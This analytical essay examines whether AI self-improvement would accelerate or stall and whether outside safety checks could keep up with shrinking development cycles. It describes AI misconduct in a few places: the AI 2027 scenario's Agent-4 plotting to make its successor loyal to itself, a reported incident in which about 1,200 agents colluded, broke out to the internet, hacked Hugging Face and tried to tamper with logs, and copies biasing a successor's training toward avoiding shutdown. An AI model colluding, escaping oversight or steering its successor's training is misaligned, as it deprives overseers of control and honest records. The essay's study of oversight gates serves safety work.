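Nobody expects infinite progress, but the example shows that the same loop can die away or explode depending on how quickly the research gets harder, which is an empirical question. The example assumes that every improvement goes into use immediately, whereas training a leading model takes months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how much the time between rounds of research could matter. Eth and Davidson think this delay could shrink. If better methods made training thirty times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective computation in a third of the time.

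In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) vary the initial speed-up from automation, the rate at which research gets harder and the distance to the ultimate limits of software. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

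These are informed guesses. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, and the authors estimated the limits partly from interviews about how much more efficient software could become. One author later agreed in an online discussion that a much wider range for the limits would be reasonable. That would put more probability on the most dramatic explosions.

This version does not need a single program that rewrites itself, but it still concentrates ownership and computing power. One company holds the weights and decides which improvements to adopt. It also needs the chips, because a rival that stole the weights but could run only a hundred copies would have a hundred researchers rather than a million. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore expect a software-driven explosion to concentrate power in one company or country. That outcome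 is politically much closer to Yudkowsky's single winner than to Hanson's economy.

### A scenario and a warning

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, turns the company-level argument into a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a series of models that help with AI research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because writing code was just one of the limits on the research.

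By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week. They would go faster if they had more chips for their experiments. The copies work on a successor, Agent-5. Their developers want Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead.

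The story depends on a long series of guesses about speeds and dates, so it is less useful as a forecast than as an illustration of how little self-modification a dangerous loop would need. Agent-4 doesn't have to edit its own weights to get an AI with the goals it prefers, because it can influence the training of the next model. The story also includes the short cycles that the lone-system view requires, although a busy research organisation produces them.

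Chan and colleagues, a more prominent group, backed the same mechanism in their September 2026 paper. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper doesn't independently confirm their argument, but it does show that people inside the companies concerned find it plausible. Those people are well placed to judge, though they also have an interest in how powerful their products seem.

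One estimate of the size of the automated workforce is based on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models produce an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks in which an attempt lasts up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with only thousands of human researchers at a leading company. The estimate could be about ten times too high or too low.

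That estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would devote its entire capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. But even a tenth of that capacity would give two million researchers, so the workforce would be very large even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. It is harder to estimate how much two million extra researchers would achieve.

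Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. This is only weak evidence that ten times more researchers would speed it up dramatically, because shortages of other inputs, such as computation and data, could still limit progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge several such limits and call the evidence preliminary and mixed. In their main calculation, which leaves out shortages of computation and data, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

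### Slower loops through the economy

Revenue from AI can also fund better AI. A better model attracts more customers, and its developer can spend the income on chips and data for the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) includes this loop alongside the direct one, in which AI finds better algorithms. The two loops can reinforce each other. If research stalls for lack of computation, income from customers can pay for more, so two loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone might sustain it together.

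To speed up AI research, a model needs to be good at a fairly narrow range of work, such as making training code more efficient. The income loop requires broader abilities, because to earn more money the model has to become more useful to hospitals, law firms or other customers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the narrow abilities could improve quickly while the broad ones improve slowly. A company would then make rapid progress on its research benchmarks without a matching rise in income.

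Income also complicates the idea of self-sustaining acceleration, which assumes that outside inputs stay fixed. Chips that a company buys with investors' money are an outside input, but it makes sense to count chips bought with AI's earnings as part of the loop if they lead to better AI. An explosion of this sort could therefore advance far without passing Eth and Davidson's stricter test, in which the stock of chips never grows.

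Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide hardware progress into better chip designs and greater chip production. AI might help engineers design a faster chip, and later AI and robots might build and run more chip factories. They use "AI-technology" explosion for the case where AI improves both software and chip technology, and "full-stack" explosion for the case where AI expands chip production as well. They think either could begin gradually and still become very fast.

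No program can complete these loops by editing itself. New chips need designers, makers of specialized equipment, factories, power stations and paying customers, and the work takes years. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues expect a full-stack explosion to be spread across many countries and industries. Hanson's picture therefore becomes more plausible as hardware contributes more of the progress, while the single company remains the better model for rapid gains in software.

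How much an AI depends on the outside world for data varies by field. An AI that works on code can run its program, see whether it passes the tests and learn from the result. An AI that designs medicines may have to wait for results from a laboratory or clinical trial. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028, so developers will depend more on data that AI generates or that people collect at greater cost.

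Technology could also advance very quickly without speeding up progress in AI itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even with no software feedback loop and no further growth in computing power. Governments would struggle to handle so many new medicines and weapons, but this would be an intelligence explosion only if AI were also speeding up the development of AI.

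### Whether many copies are one system

Someone who expects runaway improvement in a single system can reply that the company-level view still describes such a system. All the copies have the same weights, so they know the same things, tend to make the same mistakes and may share any unwanted goals that training produced. When the company adopts a better model, it can replace every copy at once. On this reading, the 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* are a single system that runs on many chips and improves as a unit.

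Shared errors are the strongest part of this reply. Suppose each reviewer misses one harmful change in ten. If three reviewers make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss the same change about one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it nearly one time in ten, so the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same concern about society, where institutions that rely on shared models could fail together.

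Shared goals could have a similar effect even if the copies never communicated. If thousands of copies were choosing training data for a successor, and all slightly preferred examples in which an AI avoids being switched off, their small preferences would skew the successor's training data in the same direction. Unrelated models might have preferences just as bad, but those preferences would be less likely to match.

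Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour, though, because what a copy does also depends on its instructions, its tools and the work it has already seen. If a company tells one copy to break into a program and another to defend it, the two will work against each other. Copies that keep their own notes and edit their own harnesses can diverge further.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of the company's agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The agents cooperated without being asked to, but they had to exchange messages to do it, as separate agents would.

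Copies can therefore share a flaw without always acting as one. They also don't have to agree with one another to form a single locus, which depends only on who adopts the changes.

The reply also doesn't show that an intelligence explosion needs a self-modifying system, since the copies can train a successor while their own weights stay the same. The company could also give the research to several unrelated models instead of copies of one. Eth and Davidson's loop would still work if the models were good enough researchers, and those reviewing the work would be less likely to miss the same mistakes.

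## The case that self-improvement slows before it runs away

Most sceptics accept that AI can help with AI research, but they argue that each round of improvement makes the next one harder or more expensive, so progress slows long before it produces a superintelligence. Some of the obstacles they describe would stop both a single company with a fixed stock of chips and a whole economy, while others would stop only the company.

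### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that Chalmers and Bostrom expect to follow. He argues that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds, much as fishing gets slower in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

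In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, fell sharply. In their best-known example, sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

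But chip density kept doubling because, as Bloom and colleagues explain, research effort grew enough to offset the fall in productivity. In a self-improvement loop, AI could supply that extra effort itself.

Between 1971 and 2014 there was time for about 21 doublings of chip density, and research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the one before. In Eth and Davidson's hypothetical example, every doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of AI researchers, and progress accelerated as long as each doubling took less than twice the work of the last. The 14 per cent rise for chips is far below that threshold. If AI software in the example behaved like chip density, each doubling would take a little over half as long as the previous one.

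Nobody knows whether AI self-improvement behaves like chip density, and making chips denser never doubled the number of chip designers. The calculation shows only that a steep fall in research productivity isn't enough to determine whether self-improvement slows or runs away. Thorstad warns that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but the AI workforce compounds too.

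Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long rapid growth can last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad makes a similar objection to Chalmers's Turing example, because Turing worked at the very start of computing, when many easy discoveries were still available.

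Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can respond by making a weaker claim. *rebooting the singularity*, by a co-author of Tom Davidson's, describes their joint paper, which separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes AI only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument therefore counts heavily against the prospect of machines as far above people as people are above mice, but much less against the prospect of several years of progress happening in one.

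### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He points out that if intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years, which is hard to believe.

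Whether improvement appears to slow depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right scale for measuring intelligence.

Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and one candidate now comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that this length has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. The trend is weaker as a reply to Thorstad's argument than to his request,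 because developers were also adding chips and staff very quickly during those years, and it doesn't show what would happen if they stopped adding them.

### Experiments need computing power

Even a company with millions of automated researchers would have to test their ideas, and testing a new training method means training a model with it. Whether a shortage of chips for these experiments would stop the loop depends on whether computing power and research labor are complements or substitutes.

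Ovens and bakers are complements, because once the ovens are full, hiring more bakers produces no more bread. Lorries and trains are closer to substitutes, because a firm that is short of lorries can send more goods by rail. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

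Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted towards it. Their estimate of 2.58 makes the two inputs strong substitutes. If so, clever researchers could make up for missing chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully.

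They then changed one assumption, counting only the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, because a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

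If AI researchers can substitute for experiments, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as research doesn't get harder too quickly. If the two are complements, the fixed supply of experiments limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed group of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

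Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The first result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way.

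The best reply to the argument that a chip shortage would slow self-improvement is that AI could learn more from small experiments. If results from a training run one-thousandth the size hold for the full-size model, the chips needed for one large experiment can run a thousand small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change whether an explosion is possible. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

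A shortage of chips could also limit the value of better algorithms after researchers find them. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a possible counterargument. Developers may have found methods suited to ever larger runs because they expected ever larger runs, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have had reason to look for different methods.

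### When only part of the work improves

AI will probably improve some parts of model-building much more than others. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the program runs only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar calculation to show how self-improvement could start strongly and then stall.

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A is overall efficiency and A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, then

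1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

Each fraction on the right is the amount of resources one process needs per unit of output. When A1 and A2 are both 1, the total is 2 and A, the efficiency of the whole, is 0.5. Suppose AI makes the second process a hundred times as efficient but can't help with the first. The second fraction falls to 0.01, the total falls to 1.01, and A rises to 0.99, which is not quite double.

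Most of that gain comes early. Doubling A2 from 1 to 2 raises A by a third, but going from 10 to 100 raises it by only 9 per cent, and another tenfold increase raises it by less than 1 per cent. This weakens the loop, because AI gets better at improving A2 only when A goes up. Progress may accelerate while the second process still uses a large share of the resources. After that, further improvements to A2 save little, and A can never pass 1 while A1 stays at 1. The result is a growth spurt, whereas an explosion would require A to keep rising at an increasing rate.

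If AI also improves the first process, the ceiling rises. A hundredfold gain in both processes takes overall efficiency, A, from 0.5 to 50. If A1 improves only tenfold while A2 improves a hundredfold, A reaches about 9. Over time, the process that improves more slowly limits overall efficiency, so AI has to keep speeding up work on that one too. Some components can't improve for long. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency.

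AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found better algorithms for training language models. According to Whitfill and Wu, these reduced training time by 1 per cent. That is a useful saving for a company that spends billions on training, but it is far from a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

A temporary spurt can still be large. The second process in the example above accounted for half of the original cost, but if it had accounted for 99 per cent, making it almost free would have raised overall efficiency nearly a hundredfold. Knowing that the spurt was temporary would do little to reassure someone worried about the consequences of such a jump.

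Work that only people can do may also slow self-improvement. Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, with less computing power for each.

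The limit set by human labour depends on how far work on one task can replace work on another. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and research needs all of them in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour makes research ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's example. Tadepalli allows extra work on some tasks to partly make up for less work on others. With the degree of flexibility used in the paper's main calculation, the ceiling rises to about 370 times. A modest change in the assumed flexibility, which nobody can measure well, therefore greatly weakens the objection.

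In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for humans, but an explosion can still occur if the share of those tasks shrinks fast enough. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations, and efficiency was usually the weaker of the two conditions. The model may overstate the chance of an explosion because it leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training.

### Losses, judgement and crowded research

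In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the human share of the work. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing their successors, but thinks so much is lost at each step that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

One source of slowdown is that automated research is narrow. An agent can work on lowering a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, but a lower test loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers do this by combining many ideas at once and relying heavily on intuition. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that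 they can use it but can't fully write it down.

AI may still be able to acquire tacit knowledge. Language models learned to write fluent prose although nobody could have given them a complete set of rules for it. Cunningham and colleagues also report an Anthropic test of decisions in AI research, in which the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and making one good decision is much easier than running a research programme for a year. But the result is evidence that research judgement can improve as models do, and Lambert's argument depends on it not improving.

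He also expects quickly diminishing returns from running many agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. In his view, having AI do the planning wouldn't solve this, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. He thinks it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem.

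*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes OpenAI's claim that roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Large numbers of agents can apparently work on one problem, but the example doesn't show that the last few thousand contributed much. It also may not carry over to AI research, because a computer can check a proof, but no program can confirm that a research direction is promising.

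In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, Davidson's co-author defends copying one talented engineer, arguing that a company that hires new people instead must eventually settle for worse ones. A commenter replies that the copies would share blind spots. Both can be right, since copies might be excellent at running many known experiments but poor at thinking of new ones.

Lambert's remaining objection is organisational. People decide which projects get scarce chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of them to AI without supervision. He regards this as a small source of friction, and it could disappear if the AI's choices began to earn better returns than the managers'.

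If people and AI are good at different parts of research, developers could try to improve the combination. Weston and Foerster argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that humans and AI improving together is a safer route to superintelligence. The approach makes most sense while Lambert is right about judgement, because a company that removed its researchers would then slow itself down. If AI caught up in judgement too, a company that kept its researchers would be giving up speed for safety. Progress could still accelerate under co-improvement, since a fixed number of people would be working with better and better AI.

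### What a broader loop could get around

A chip shortage is the clearest example of an obstacle that stops a self-improvement loop inside one company but not one that runs through the wider economy. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run out of computing power for experiments. The wider economy can keep adding to the supply, but this takes electricity, money and public consent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

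Missing judgement and repeated ideas would also slow a lone system more than an industry. A program working without people stops at the first essential task it can't do. An industry has thousands of researchers and several unrelated models, so it would keep going, though partly at human speed. Uneven gains could slow just one system or the whole industry. When one company's AI can't improve A1, another group may find a way to do it, perhaps with no help from AI. If nobody can, every group's progress speeds up briefly and then stalls.

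Ideas get harder to find for every self-improvement loop, because all loops are searching for the same ideas, but a broad loop can add more searchers. Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more total work, if society keeps adding resources and finding better ways to share knowledge. He expects individual methods to follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, rapid progress and then smaller gains, after which a new way of working may begin another curve. If the difficulty grows faster than all the effort that people and AI can add, both concentrated and broad loops slow down.

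Physical limits would also stop improvement in both hardware and software. The transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and no algorithm can reduce the computation needed for a hard problem to nothing. Nobody knows how far today's software is from its limits, so a self-improvement loop could stall almost immediately or run for many more doublings.

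## Which conditions each outcome requires

If self-improvement doesn't stall early, we still need to ask whether progress speeds itself up and whether developers adopt changes faster than outsiders can check them. People who worry about a single self-modifying system tend to answer both questions at once, but simple arithmetic is enough to separate them.

### Cycles and checks

In this invented example, one developer improves one AI system. The first cycle takes 90 days, and each later cycle takes 0.8 times as long as the one before because the improved system speeds up the work. Each change improves the system by 10 per cent on some agreed measure. When the developer adopts a change, an outside examiner starts a 14-day check, and the developer carries on without waiting for the result.

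Cycle n therefore lasts 90 × 0.8^(n−1) days. The examiner keeps up for more than a year. The check on the first change ends on day 104, and the developer doesn't adopt the second change until day 162. The ninth cycle still lasts 15 days, but the tenth, which begins near day 390, lasts about 12 and is the first cycle shorter than a check. By day 445 the developer has adopted twenty changes and the examiner has finished eleven checks. The cycles never total more than 450 days, so in theory infinitely many changes fit into that time.

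No real process would get that far, but the timing shows that a record of finishing every check on time is poor evidence about the next few months if cycles are shrinking. At the end of the first year, the examiner has finished every check before the next change arrived, yet is less than four weeks from falling behind.

Progress accelerates in this example because each 10 per cent gain takes less time than the last. The acceleration depends on the size of the gains as well as the length of the cycles. If each gain were only half the last, as in Chalmers's shrinking series, the examiner would fall behind on the same day, but progress would soon dwindle. When each cycle is a fifth shorter than the last, the growth rate rises only if each gain shrinks by less than about a fifth.

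Sienicki and Sienicki write the timing problem as τ_capability < τ_response, where τ_capability is the time between consequential changes and τ_response is the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. As with their gap between capability and control, they warn that the inequality alone doesn't show that safeguards have failed, since the developer may postpone deployment. In the example, all the unchecked changes could be harmless, but nobody outside would know whether they were.

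Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that AI companies publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They treat the comparison as a warning sign, and don't consider the point where the two times are equal a natural threshold. They care more about "review debt", the questions about one generation that are still open when the developer moves on to the next. This debt can build up even when every check finishes on time. If each 14-day check in the example left one odd behaviour unexplained, eight questions would already be open when the first cycle shorter than 14 days began.

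### Changing the assumptions

Suppose first that no cycle can be shorter than 20 days, perhaps because training takes that long. The cycles shrink as before until the eighth, which would have lasted 19 days but now lasts 20, as does every later cycle. The examiner always finishes with at least six days to spare. Progress speeds up for about a year and then settles at 10 per cent every 20 days, or nearly sixfold growth a year. That is still fast, but the growth rate no longer rises. For it to keep rising, each cycle would have to bring a larger gain than the last.

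Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a general version of this limit. He defines a reproduction number,

R = χa / σ,

where a is how much better AI raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from cycle to cycle, and if R is below 1 they fade. More chips and staff can speed up the research, but unless they also shorten the cycle, those effects can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. With an R of 2 and a six-month cycle, they can't double faster than every six months, whatever the developer spends.

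However, the minimum cycle may get shorter, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that AI software must double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises that to six, because one doubling goes into shortening the training run. In a separate simple model, where training runs start at 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and it is unlikely to finish within ten months. Both results assume that developers can spread training over many chips. If they can, a 20-day minimum protects the examiner only temporarily.

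A gate is more dependable because it makes the developer wait for each check, so each cycle takes its working time plus 14 days. Any n cycles take at least 14n days, so infinitely many can't fit into a finite time. Six cycles finish by day 450, and the tenth change passes its check around day 542. The gains still compound. Once the working time has shrunk to almost nothing, the system improves by 10 per cent every 14 days, or about twelvefold a year. If the gains also grow from one cycle to the next, progress can keep accelerating even though every system is checked before it helps to build another.

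According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule of this kind: no AI should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Requiring approval slows self-improvement only if someone checks each change before approving it, since a manager who signs every request on the day it arrives doesn't slow anything down.

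A gate also sets only the order of events, and the examiner may still reach the wrong verdict. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in a fully general setting, no check that always finishes can both reject every false improvement and accept every real one. Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical literature on how to audit what a training loop is and isn't improving. The 14 days assumed for the check may be the most optimistic number in the example.

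Checks could get faster too. If each check takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the tenth takes less than two days and the examiner always keeps up. If each takes 0.9 times as long, the examiner falls behind in the seventeenth cycle, around day 437, which is about seven weeks later than if checks didn't speed up. The obvious way to speed up checks is to have AI do more of the work. *Comprehension Audits* accepts AI review as an aid to human understanding, but not as a substitute for it until someone proves that it is adequate. On that view, part of every check stays at human speed. Even one day of human reading per check is eventually too much, because the twenty-second cycle lasts only about twenty hours.

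### Many developers and one examiner

Outside checks can fall behind even when development is spread across several developers, none of whom is fast or getting faster. In one example, seven developers work separately. Each adopts one change every 90 days, and each change brings the same percentage gain as the last. Together they adopt seven changes every 90 days, while a single examiner who needs 14 days per check can finish about 6.4. The backlog grows by one change about every five months, and after ten years about 23 changes are waiting.

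A second examiner would solve this problem completely, because the shortage is in the number of checks. The lone developer with shrinking cycles poses a harder problem, because each check takes too long. With ten examiners working in parallel, no queue would form until the cycles fell below a day and a half, around day 443. But each check would still take 14 days, while the developer kept building. If the fifteenth change had a fault, the examiners would discover it only after the developer had built nine more changes on top of it.

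Extra staff can shorten a check that divides into separate tests, but they can't do much when each step depends on the last. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights depend on earlier steps in this way, for both AI systems and their human overseers, so thinking faster speeds up the work but adding workers doesn't. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in under four days. If that is right, developers have an advantage over examiners, because AI systems doing research can get faster and human examiners can't. But the claim is a prediction from a model, and plenty of safety testing is routine work that can be split among many workers.

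Outside checks can fall behind in two ways. Unexamined changes may pile up, which more examiners can fix. Or developers may build on a change before anyone has finished checking it. Fixing this requires shorter checks, more time between changes, or a rule that developers can't build on a change until it has been checked.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. The examples give these results:

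| Condition | For self-sustaining acceleration | For changes outrunning outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Neither | Neither |
| Few loci | Neither | Neither |
| Cycles that are short in absolute terms | Neither | Neither |
| Cycles shorter than one check | Neither | Sufficient; necessary only if one developer makes one change at a time |
| Strong enough feedback | Necessary and sufficient | Neither |
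| No working gate | Neither | Necessary, not sufficient |

Acceleration doesn't have to be concentrated in one system or a few places, because improvements at one company can lead to improvements at others. Burtsev shows that a group of developers can have a combined R above 1 even when every member's own R is below 1. For example, each improvement at one of two companies might lead, one cycle later, to 0.7 as much improvement at the same company and 0.5 as much at the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. An initial improvement of size 1 would fade to 0.7, 0.49 and then 0.34 over three cycles if the company were isolated, but the total across both companies would grow to 1.2, 1.44 and then 1.73.

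Burtsev also simulates competing closed laboratories and an open network of developers. The open network takes 2.8 years to get from his threshold for human-level AI to his threshold for superintelligence, while the closed laboratories take 6.1, even though the open network starts with less research effort and a longer cycle. He chose the parameters to illustrate mechanisms, so the result shows that an open network could be faster but is little evidence of how likely that is.

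Short cycles are neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration, since progress can accelerate on a steady 90-day cycle or hold a constant rate on an hourly one. Acceleration requires strong feedback. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at an elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency must make further improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, through all the routes by which AI helps research. This condition nearly restates the definition of acceleration, but it can be measured. Fully automated research doesn't guarantee feedback this strong, since ideas may get harder to find too quickly. Rapid progress doesn't prove it either. Burtsev points out that money and chips can produce fast progress with an R below 1, and that an R slightly above 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time.

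Whether outside checks keep up depends on how long a check takes relative to a cycle. A 400-day check falls behind a 300-day cycle, while a five-minute automatic check keeps up even with an hourly one. The lack of a gate matters because a gate that covers every developer would make them all wait. But checks can keep up without a gate, as the examiner in the first example did for nine cycles.

A runaway needs feedback above the threshold, no working gate, and enough changes to overwhelm the checks before progress slows down. One system, few loci and fast cycles aren't enough, even together, because they don't determine how strong the feedback is or whether changes have to wait for a check.

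### The scenarios compared

The best-known scenarios differ a good deal in which conditions they include:

| Scenario | One system? | Few loci? | Fast cycles? | Does progress accelerate? | Do outside checks fall behind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Expected, not required | Expected | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Bostrom | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes, if recalcitrance falls | Depends on the speed |
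| Hanson | No | No | Possibly | It jumps to a faster rate | Less likely |
| Drexler | No | Not required | Not required | Possibly | Possibly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Arguable: many copies of one model | Usually one company | In the quickest versions | Yes, if research gets harder slowly enough | Depends on a gate |
| *AI 2027* | Arguable: many copies of one model | One company | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the story |

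None of the six requires a lone program that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky comes closest to requiring one, but in 2013 he wrote of smarter-than-human "agencies" rather than agents, to include well-coordinated groups. He also distinguished his thesis from a general economic speed-up of the kind Hanson modelled. The Hanson entry on outside checks follows Yudkowsky's sketch of a world economy that doubles every month to a year, leaving people some chance to react. Yudkowsky offered this as a rough account of Hanson's view and noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

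The scenarios differ most clearly in whether decisions are concentrated in a few places. Yudkowsky's scenario, *AI 2027* and the usual software explosion concentrate them in one place, while Hanson's scenario spreads them across an economy. Drexler's AI services could fit either pattern, since a single company might own them all. This difference affects who ends up with power more than whether progress accelerates.

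### Why few loci cut both ways

One developer is easier to check and to halt than seven. An examiner who can finish 6.4 checks in 90 days could check one developer's quarterly change six times, using a different method each time, but would average less than one check each across seven developers. If a single team adopts all the changes, halting that team halts the improvement. Nobody can halt improvement that way when a thousand groups have each downloaded a model and are modifying it separately.

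Much of this advantage disappears once there are two developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, so a company that pauses could lose its position without making the world safer. Having only a few developers may therefore be a problem, because there are enough rivals to keep a race going but not many to catch one another's mistakes.

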